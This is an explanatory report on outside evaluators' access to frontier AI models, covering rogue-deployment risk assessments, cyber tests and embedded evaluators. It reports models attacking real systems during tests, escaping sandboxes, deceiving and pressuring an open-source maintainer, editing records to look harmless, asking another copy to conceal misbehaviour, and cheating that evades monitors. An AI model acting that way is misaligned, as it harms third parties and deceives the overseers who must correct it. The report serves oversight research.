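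METR did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this judgment partly on OpenAI's own benchmark scores.

In some of the incidents, Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more worrying tendencies, such as a systematic pursuit of power. But a company can catch clumsy misbehaviour and still miss careful misbehaviour, so METR said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less. It added that an ordinary pre-release test could not rule out hidden misbehaviour, because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

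Evaluators may also learn less from the reasoning traces of newer models, even with the same access. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its trace and better at controlling what appears there.

### The Frontier Risk Report

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed companies rather than a single model. It examined whether the AI agents that developers use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

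Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw reasoning traces. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts could appear in the public report.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes evidence on agents' capabilities from six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. Where progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, skills that a rogue deployment would need.

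Some of the evidence could only have come from the companies. For example, information about the models' architecture showed that none of the companies' best models could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them in the trace. An evaluator who only sends prompts might suspect this but couldn't confirm it. METR also used incidents that companies had reported to it privately. It relied on the companies' word for some points, including that they hadn't deliberately trained the traces to look readable.

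METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. It expected this to change considerably within months. METR says the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access let it set an upper limit on the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects". It was writing for its supporters and had some reason to present the project favourably, but the conclusion does cover more than a test of one model could.

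The terms were better for METR than in its earlier work with companies, though they left the companies a good deal of control. METR sets them out:

- Companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to comments.
- A company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
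- A company could leave without any public notice, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information.

METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from cases noted in the report. Readers have to trust its judgement on that. They also can't tell whether other companies joined and then left. If companies with worrying results were more likely to leave, the four that remained would look safer than the industry as a whole.

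METR also admits that it depends on good relationships with the companies and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies, although customers and governments might have found them useful.

### AISI's tests of the Astra models

When a model succeeds at a test, the result can be informative even if the public knows little about the evaluator's access. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports results for three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI designed the network with stronger security than its earlier ones and did not deliberately add a vulnerability.

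Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of about $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429, and an infrastructure fault ended its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which would still be enough for an attacker who can try again.

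The test had limits unrelated to model access. Nobody was defending the network, and it was smaller than most companies' networks, with no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login details but were effectively in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. The results therefore show that the models could take over a well-protected network from inside, but not whether they could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately.

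AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) specifies only that the "cyber safeguards" were disabled, so it isn't clear exactly which version AISI tested. Thesis9 takes this to include the models' refusal training as well as the filters. Whether the refusal training was disabled hardly matters for the Astra models, since they did the task. It matters more for Sol, because the ordinary version rarely responds to advanced cybersecurity requests even with its filters off. A version that kept its refusal training might have failed partly because of that training. AISI notes that Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

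Another evaluator's results suggest that Astra does improve on Sol, but by less than a jump from zero to full marks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on its tests of long cyberattacks rose from 27% with Sol to 59% with Astra. On its hard challenges with real software and hardware, the rate rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

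AISI's result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity. One of OpenAI's criteria for that rating is whether a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

### Who decides what evaluators can publish

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. The terms let a tester use the work for research and academic publication, as long as the use is non-commercial, discloses no confidential information and has OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

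One excerpt defines confidential information to include the outputs of any model, version or snapshot that OpenAI hasn't released to the public by the proposed publication date, and anything a tester created or discovered by using it. Under this wording, results from a helpful-only version would stay confidential even after the ordinary model's release, because the public never gets the helpful-only version. OpenAI can permit publication, and evaluators have published such results, but they need permission for the tests that are most informative about dangerous capabilities.

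A separate excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential, which may be one reason so many cells in a table of access terms are empty. Another excerpt ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the findings would be of little use to anyone deciding whether to rely on the model.

The terms METR worked under changed as it received more information. In its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR noted that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report, which had not been true of any other report on its website. In exchange, METR got evidence it would otherwise have lacked. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR determine that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to the assurance checklist made METR more confident that its measurements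 weren't misleading.

The same approval requirement applied to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Sol. For Sol, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. But because OpenAI kept the legal right to block some conclusions, METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The Frontier Risk Report partly solved this by letting companies decide which of their own facts could be published, while METR decided what the report said.

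Evaluators also withhold some information from their own colleagues. METR has six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This reduces the risk of leaks but leaves fewer people to check the work before publication.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it model access and free tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering.

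### Researchers who only have the public model

Most safety researchers have no agreement with a developer, so they work with the public versions of models, which may refuse their questions. In SecureBio's comparisons, Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than half of a test on techniques that any molecular biology laboratory uses, such as putting DNA into bacteria or detecting a protein in a sample. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions about high-concern human pathogens. Such refusals also led Zhao and Dong to make their own helpful-only models.

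OpenAI's trusted-access scheme, Daybreak, gives approved security users a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cyber requests. OpenAI still monitors how they use it and, according to Thesis9, vets people who want this broader access. The scheme is for people who defend computer systems, so a biologist who wants to measure what a model knows about viruses would need another arrangement.

Researchers can run and alter open-weight models without the developer's permission. METR lists 15 model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026. It carried out 12 in partnership with developers. The other three had no company involvement, and all were on models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. An evaluator can also test a closed model without its developer's help, but only after release and in the form the public gets.

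### Why the record can't settle how much access matters

The published cases are a small and probably unrepresentative sample. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* mentions research on more than 30 leading systems, while miclchen's list gives AISI's access times for only three models. Developers and evaluators choose what to disclose, and both have more reason to disclose generous terms than poor ones. This bias isn't complete, since Anthropic disclosed the short notice it gave for Sonnet 4.5.

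Companies often leave even the tests themselves largely undescribed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' reports against a list of what readers need to know about a chemical or biological test. OpenAI's report on o3 fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's on Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23. Without knowing how a company ran a test, readers can't work out how an outsider's access affected the result.

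The cases also differ in too many ways to compare directly. Between GPT-5 and Sol, METR's access changed, but so did the model, its tendency to cheat and how well METR's tasks could measure the model's abilities. Someone who looked only at access and the width of the confidence interval might conclude that better access makes estimates less precise.

To isolate the effect of access, an evaluator would have to run the same tests on the same checkpoint at several access levels. It might start with a week of ordinary queries, then add a helpful-only version, then fine-tuning, and record how much the score rose each time. A different team would have to do each stage, because what a team learned at one level would help it at the next.

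Evaluators have made parts of this comparison. OpenAI reports that outside testers in cybersecurity and biology ran GPT-5 with and without its safety mitigations, and SecureBio later tested Sol and its railfree version from the same checkpoint. SecureBio's DNA-screening results show how much of a frontier model's capability refusals can hide. But neither comparison varies the evaluator's time, the scaffold or access to internals, so the best evidence on those factors still comes from experiments on smaller models and from developers' own tests.

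## Security risks and incidents when evaluators get more access

Developers often cite security when they limit outside evaluators' access, which can refer to three separate risks. An outsider could obtain the model's weights or the developer's trade secrets through an evaluator. Someone could misuse the version of the model that evaluators receive, which may have no refusals or filters. The model itself could also do unintended harm during a test. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed cases of models attacking real systems or people during cybersecurity tests. There is much less public evidence of leaks or misuse through evaluators.

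Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, mapped the risks of outside access for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. Their access-risk matrix sets types of access, from ordinary queries to training data and computing hardware, against seven risks, and gives each combination an indicative severity. The risks are:

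- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities from knowledge of how the developer trained it;
- tampering with the model;
- bypassing its safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
- stolen credentials;
- access that stays open after the work has ended.

Hurel and colleagues argue against treating black-box access as simply safe and white-box access as simply dangerous. Access that looks harmless can be a first step towards a more serious attack. They focus on harm that people cause, deliberately or by mistake, and mostly leave aside harm that a model causes by itself. Public disclosures of that kind of harm began two months after they published.

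### What log-probabilities can reveal

Evaluators can use log-probabilities to measure how likely rare answers are without drawing many samples, but log-probabilities also contain information about how the developer built the model. In its last step, a language model turns a list of internal numbers into one logit for each token in its vocabulary. The length of that list is the model's width, which developers of closed models usually keep secret.

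Suppose the width is 4,000 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Each of the 100,000 logits is a weighted sum of the same 4,000 numbers, and each logit's weights are the same for every prompt, so the logits can vary in only 4,000 independent ways. If someone collects the full list of logits for 5,000 varied prompts, they can reproduce all the lists by scaling and adding about 4,000 of them. The number of lists needed reveals the width. Log-probabilities reveal nearly as much, because for any one prompt they differ from the logits only by a constant, which raises the number needed to at most 4,001.

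Nicholas Carlini and others went further in 2024 and extracted the last layer of a production language model, though that layer alone isn't enough to run the model. A bigger commercial worry is distillation, in which a competitor trains a copy on the model's outputs. Training on the full set of token probabilities gives the copy more information than training on only the chosen token. But distillation doesn't require an evaluator's access. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models by abusing its ordinary API with large-scale automated queries.

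A developer can limit the leak by returning probabilities only for text that the evaluator supplies. For a four-token answer, the evaluator would receive four numbers instead of 400,000. Those numbers are enough to measure how likely the answer is, but the evaluator can no longer see what else the model might have written.

### Has a model leaked through an evaluator?

Of Hurel and colleagues' examples, the leak of Meta's LLaMA is the closest to evaluator access. In February 2023, Meta distributed the model, including its weights, to approved outside researchers, and the complete model then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. The leak is therefore a good argument against sending weights to many outsiders, but it is weak evidence about the risk of letting a few evaluators run analyses on a developer's own servers.

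Their other examples involve different kinds of insider or supplier. US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about the company's AI data centres. A contractor's folder, left open to the public, contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's AI. None of the examples involves an evaluator leaking a closed model it was testing. Hurel and colleagues warn that companies disclose few incidents, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that evaluators are safe.

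*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) rates possible threats from 1 to 5 on two scales: the attacker's resources and how much the threat depends on somebody's intent. An accidentally published API key scores 1 on both scales, and espionage by a government scores 5 on both. An evaluator who carelessly stores credentials where outsiders can find them scores 3 for resources and 2 for intent. The distinction is useful because a contract with penalties may make evaluators more careful but won't deter a foreign intelligence service.

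Someone with a stolen key could misuse a helpful-only model. Hurel and colleagues describe a comparable theft from August 2025, when attackers stole the access tokens of an AI chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts. The attackers used the tokens to take large volumes of customer data. The companies' own passwords didn't help, because the attackers came in through a supplier they trusted. None of the 2026 incidents involved a person misusing an evaluator's access in this way.

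### Models that attacked real systems during tests

Four sets of incidents came to light in about two weeks. OpenAI disclosed the first on 21 July 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the second on 30 July. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two more, both from tests by outside evaluators. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) described one of these in more detail the same day.

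| Incident | Who ran the test | Configuration | How it came to light | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | OpenAI, internally | An isolated environment, which the models broke out of | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion; OpenAI then said its models were responsible | Offline environments and stronger containment |
| Three Anthropic incidents, the earliest in April | Anthropic, with Irregular's test environment | Filters and monitoring off, safety training in place; internet open by mistake | Anthropic searched its past transcripts | More transcript monitoring and stricter checks on vendors |
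| OpenAI models in Irregular's tests | Irregular, an external evaluator | Reduced safeguards; internet open by mistake | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | Irregular paused the tests and added safeguards to the environment |
| Attacks on people and projects online, 25–28 July | AISI, an external evaluator | Cyber filters off; internet open on purpose | AISI's security monitoring noticed unusual data transfers | Tighter network controls, live monitoring and a review of test design |

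The Hugging Face incident is the only one that didn't involve an outside evaluator or its environment, and it had the most agents. Hugging Face hosts openly available models and datasets. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI began cybersecurity experiments on 8 July that launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. They broke out of their environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's production systems. So a developer that refuses all outside access would still face this danger in its own tests.

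The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six, all "capture-the-flag" hacking exercises, in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In every run, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but this didn't make it stop.

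Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model took and used that company's credentials. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

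An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped once it identified the target as real. Anthropic saw this as a possible sign that more advanced models respond more appropriately, but acknowledged that three uncontrolled incidents were not enough to show this.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion. The fault in Irregular's environment also affected OpenAI. In one of Irregular's tests, an OpenAI model attacked a real website whose domain name matched the fictional target's, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular found no effect beyond the site's own data, though its audit was unfinished when OpenAI published its statement.

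### The AISI incident

AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access in its tests so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It ran one challenge 122 times across seven models and found 19 actions outside the scope of the test in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to run malicious code. Sol registered accounts with outside services and made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, but OpenAI reports that this set-up did not work. AISI found no evidence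 of real-world harm, though in several cases only a person's vigilance prevented it.

The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI detected it on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. General security monitoring caught it, since AISI had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. The models' instructions listed the networks they could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. The prompt can't fully explain the behaviour, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed and still broke the rules.

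Sol's two actions came from one run, so the other nine runs must be Mythos 5's. That is 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of Sol's 35 (3%). But the runs were not independent. One agent publicly posted offers to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. One agent's behaviour could therefore spread to later runs and raise the total. This also matters for the capability result, because an agent that builds on an earlier agent's work isn't making a fresh attempt at the task.

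Some commentators questioned whether tests like this one demonstrate "rogue" AI, since the evaluators had asked the models to hack something. *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier thought it fair to conclude that the models had exceeded their authorised scope. Outsiders could check this because AISI had published some of its prompts, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done for their incidents.

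### How much did the evaluators' access contribute?

Switching off the filters was part of the cause. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did. But it also says that its three models were not helpful-only versions, so ordinary safety training was not enough to prevent the attacks. AISI likewise said it had not been clear before that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions not to misuse the internet. These incidents therefore don't show what a helpful-only model would do with the same tools. It might be more dangerous if the training that removes refusals also removes a model's tendency to stop when it realises that a target is real.

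The harm was possible because a capable agent had a hacking task, working tools and a route to the internet. Access to activations, gradients or log-probabilities played no reported part. Studying the activations of a model with no tools can't cause this kind of incident, because the model has no way to act on anything.

Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to a failure of the test set-up than of alignment. This is a reasonable reading of the runs in which the models believed they were in a simulation. It fits the AISI incident less well, because AISI had allowed Mythos 5 to access the internet and nobody had told it to deceive people. AISI says it can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

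The problem may not be solved in newer models. In September 2026, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Simulations are a safer way to study this behaviour.

### Letting evaluators work on a model they do not hold

A developer can protect the weights by keeping them on its own servers and letting evaluators send their analysis there. For example, an evaluator could submit a probe and a set of prompts. The server would run the model, apply the probe to its activations and return only the scores. Tlaie and Farrell point to existing projects that offer such tools for large models, including NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric.

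Running the analysis on the server can greatly reduce the amount of data that has to leave it. Suppose a model has 60 layers and produces 8,000 activations per layer for each token. A transcript of 1,000 tokens then yields 480 million activations, or about 960 megabytes at two bytes each, while a probe run on the server may need to return only one number. Now suppose the model's trillion weights take up two terabytes at the same precision, and the developer limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second. Copying the weights would take about 23 days, which gives the developer time to notice. But downloading the activations for 1,000 such transcripts would take 11 days, longer than many evaluators' total access time.

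Evaluators can do a lot through a remote interface, but only if it allows the analysis they need. An interface limited to approved operations would rule out methods the developer hadn't thought of. Evaluators also need to know that the server is running the right model. Tlaie and Farrell suggest checking a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. The hash is only useful if the evaluator can confirm that the public product uses the same files, apart from any agreed differences.

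Secure enclaves could protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's test. An enclave is a part of a computer whose hardware shields the code and data inside it, even from the people who operate the machine. The developer could load the model and the evaluator the test, and the enclave would release only the result they had agreed on. Tlaie and Farrell considered this the most promising technical way to keep the inputs private, but in 2025 they did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights. Well-resourced attackers might also infer secrets from a machine's timing or power use. The main drawback for the evaluator is probably lost flexibility. If a test fails for an unexpected reason, the agreed output may not include the details needed to find out why.

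Other methods are further from use. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it, but Tlaie and Farrell call this far from ready for modern language models. Differential privacy adds random noise to results so that nobody can infer sensitive details from them. This could be a serious problem for evaluators looking for rare behaviour. If the noise typically shifts a rate by one percentage point, evaluators won't be able to distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 attempts from the noise.

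On-site work avoids many of these technical problems because evaluators can examine sensitive material without taking it away. Tlaie and Farrell prefer it in principle but think it wouldn't work as an international requirement, since governments might suspect foreign evaluators of spying. They see voluntary visits as a way to start.

The Hugging Face incident led to such a visit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and unusually high limits on model use. Except where they noted otherwise, it redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But in six days they could concentrate on only about one week of events. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI had no obligation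 to make this much detail public.

### Containing the model during a test

Keeping the weights secure doesn't stop a model from misusing its tools. The surest protection is a test network with no internet connection, but this makes the test less realistic, because evaluators have to supply in advance every tool that an attacker could download. AISI compromises by building fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges and requiring a reason for any internet access.

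Isolated environments also need testing. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes how the company built offline environments and then had its strongest models try to escape. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. A small evaluator may not be able to repeat this test, especially if it needs a model that only the developer has. Developers could help by testing the evaluator's environment or by lending the evaluator one of their own, although the evaluator would then have less privacy.

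Instructions help, but they are a poor substitute for isolation. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have used the internet if the prompt had clearly set out which systems were in scope. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published in November 2026, warns against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limiting permissions, using short-lived credentials and rehearsing an emergency shutdown.

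A team can also expand permissions in stages. It might begin with the filters on and a sealed network, then switch off the filters, and only later open a few approved websites. Each step gives the team a chance to notice trouble before the model can do more damage. But a team that has access for eight days and waits a day for each of two approvals loses a quarter of its testing period. Credentials that expire when the work ends would keep access from staying open too long, but they could also interrupt a long agent run.

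Contracts can set out the scope of the work, the penalties for disclosure and who must report incidents to whom. Tlaie and Farrell add that confidentiality terms should not weaken protection for whistleblowers. But contracts affect people's behaviour and would not have stopped any of the models in these incidents. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests and how it assesses requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. This could make tests safer, but it could also give the company more control over which tests outsiders can run.

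Poor containment can delay evaluators more than any of these protections. AISI ended all related tests on 28 July and, according to the legal news service Out-Law, disabled access to the models for all its users later that day. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could not resume most evaluation work until the last days of September, two months later.

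### Why evaluators need privacy too

Most of these protections are designed to keep the developer's secrets from the evaluator. But an evaluator's test questions can also lose their value if the developer trains its next model on them, either on purpose or because the questions were in a large set of logged conversations.

Suppose an evaluator has 300 private questions about dangerous biology, and a model answers 60% correctly. The developer sees the questions and trains the model not to answer them, which lowers the score to 25%. If the training doesn't carry over to other questions, the model will still answer about 60% of new questions of similar difficulty correctly, and the evaluator would report a large improvement in safety that hadn't happened.

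Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that current arrangements protect evaluators' privacy especially poorly. An evaluator who uses an ordinary API has to send its questions to the developer's servers in readable form. Working on-site has the same weakness if the tests run on the developer's machines. A contract can forbid the developer to train on the questions, but the evaluator would struggle to detect a breach. It could hold back half the questions, then test a later model on both halves. If the model did much better on the half the developer had already seen, the evaluator would have reason to suspect a breach.

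Models can also learn about the people testing them. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out which organisation was running the sandbox, who one of the human operators was, and when the institute had done some of its research. A model with this information could more easily recognise that it was being tested.

Evaluators' privacy can conflict with monitoring, which the 2026 incidents made more urgent. A developer that reads every transcript could catch a dangerous action early, but it would also see every test question. It might help if the evaluator kept and monitored the transcripts while the developer received only records of network traffic, such as how much data leaves the test environment and where it goes. AISI's first warning came from that kind of record. But AISI had to read the transcripts to find out what the agents had done, so the evaluator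 and developer would also have to agree on when the developer may read them after an alarm.

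## Evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is employed by an outside organisation but works inside the developer, usually in its offices and on its equipment, with access similar to an employee's. How much access this means depends on which employee the company uses for comparison. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses either an employee who assesses similar risks for the company or a senior researcher working on alignment (getting models to behave as intended). By December 2026, Anthropic was hosting six people from METR, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations.

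### Why the finished model may not be enough

Outside evaluators have often tested a model's last checkpoint shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published on 29 September, gives three reasons why this falls short:

- Some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. For example, a misaligned model might start a rogue deployment or tamper with its successor.
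- Many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment and what staff do when they see something worrying.
- Evaluation awareness makes good behaviour in a test harder to trust.

Apollo's main example is the attack on Hugging Face, which happened too early in development for a test of the final checkpoint to catch. But the example doesn't show that embedded evaluators would have caught it, because OpenAI's own employees had the same access and didn't prevent the attack. To do better, an outside team would have to look for different things or raise the alarm sooner.

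Training records can also contain evidence that the finished model doesn't show. Suppose a company's monitors catch a model cheating on 2% of its training tasks early on, 30% halfway through and 1% at the end. An evaluator who receives only the last checkpoint would probably see very little cheating. The drop from 30% to 1% could mean that later training removed the habit, or that the model learned to cheat in ways the monitors miss. An evaluator with the earlier checkpoints and transcripts would know to investigate which had happened, perhaps by having people check a sample of the work that the monitors passed.

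Charnock and colleagues recommend looking for this kind of rise and sudden fall. They also suggest testing a random sample of the reinforcement learning tasks to see whether a model could earn rewards by gaming them. A sample would reveal less to a competitor than the whole collection, and the tests could run alongside training without delaying a release.

A company's own alignment tests can miss serious problems. Charnock and colleagues cite "Hacker-Opus", an Anthropic model checkpoint that sought rewards. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in it, even though it was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

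Outsiders can also vouch for claims that a company can't prove in public. For example, an evaluator could examine sensitive details of a training run and publish only the conclusion, though readers would have to trust the evaluator's judgement because they couldn't check the evidence. Apollo Research accepts that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could learn. But it argues that detecting scheming takes different skills, which one outside team could develop and use at several companies. This would require such reviews to become normal practice.

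### The pledges of September 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, Amodei offered an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. On 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

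Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is a weaker promise than Altman's, because a company could keep it by partnering with an evaluator who only tests models through an API.

The difference became important in November. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented its new agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thought the agreements plausibly fulfilled the accord but fell short of the pledge.

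OpenAI had already set out what it wanted from outside assessors in a document of 22 September, which lists four areas for review and seven principles for the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The document centres on safety claims and safety cases. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that evidence can test. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity, and it must state its assumptions and any remaining risk.

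OpenAI wanted assessors to check whether the evidence in a safety case holds up, whether staff followed the case's conditions, and whether training rewards deception or reward hacking. It proposed grey-box access for tests of safeguards against jailbreaks and misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Companies would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

Checking a company's claims is a narrower task than deciding what might go wrong. OpenAI said that access should help assessors "identify risks we may have missed", but each assessor's ability to do so depends on the access they get.

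### What Anthropic agreed with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR employee-like access. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information and publish evidence and conclusions about the risks.

The six METR staff members have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

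Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

On 5 November, three weeks after the announcement, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, a broader right than the one it described in October. The report may therefore not be a fair test of the new terms.

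METR could share its main conclusions about risk despite Anthropic's heavy redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain. Other experts might have favoured a different interpretation, but they couldn't examine the redacted evidence.

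Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and in October it was in early discussions with Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that Accenture will test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Whether Accenture meets this standard will depend partly on how much of its evaluation income comes from Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged that the field had no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

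### What OpenAI agreed with four organisations

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, and Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how models behave. The table compares the assessors' terms at OpenAI with METR's at Anthropic. A dash means the term is unknown.

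| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What risks do Anthropic's models and practices pose? | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would safeguards detect it? | What do model internals show about problems in training? | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that its tests missed? Do its monitors work? | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? |
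| Team | Six people | Six people | — | — | Staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | — | — | Six weeks from early December |
| Models and checkpoints | Internal tools roughly on a par with Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints | — | Relevant checkpoints from one run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only |
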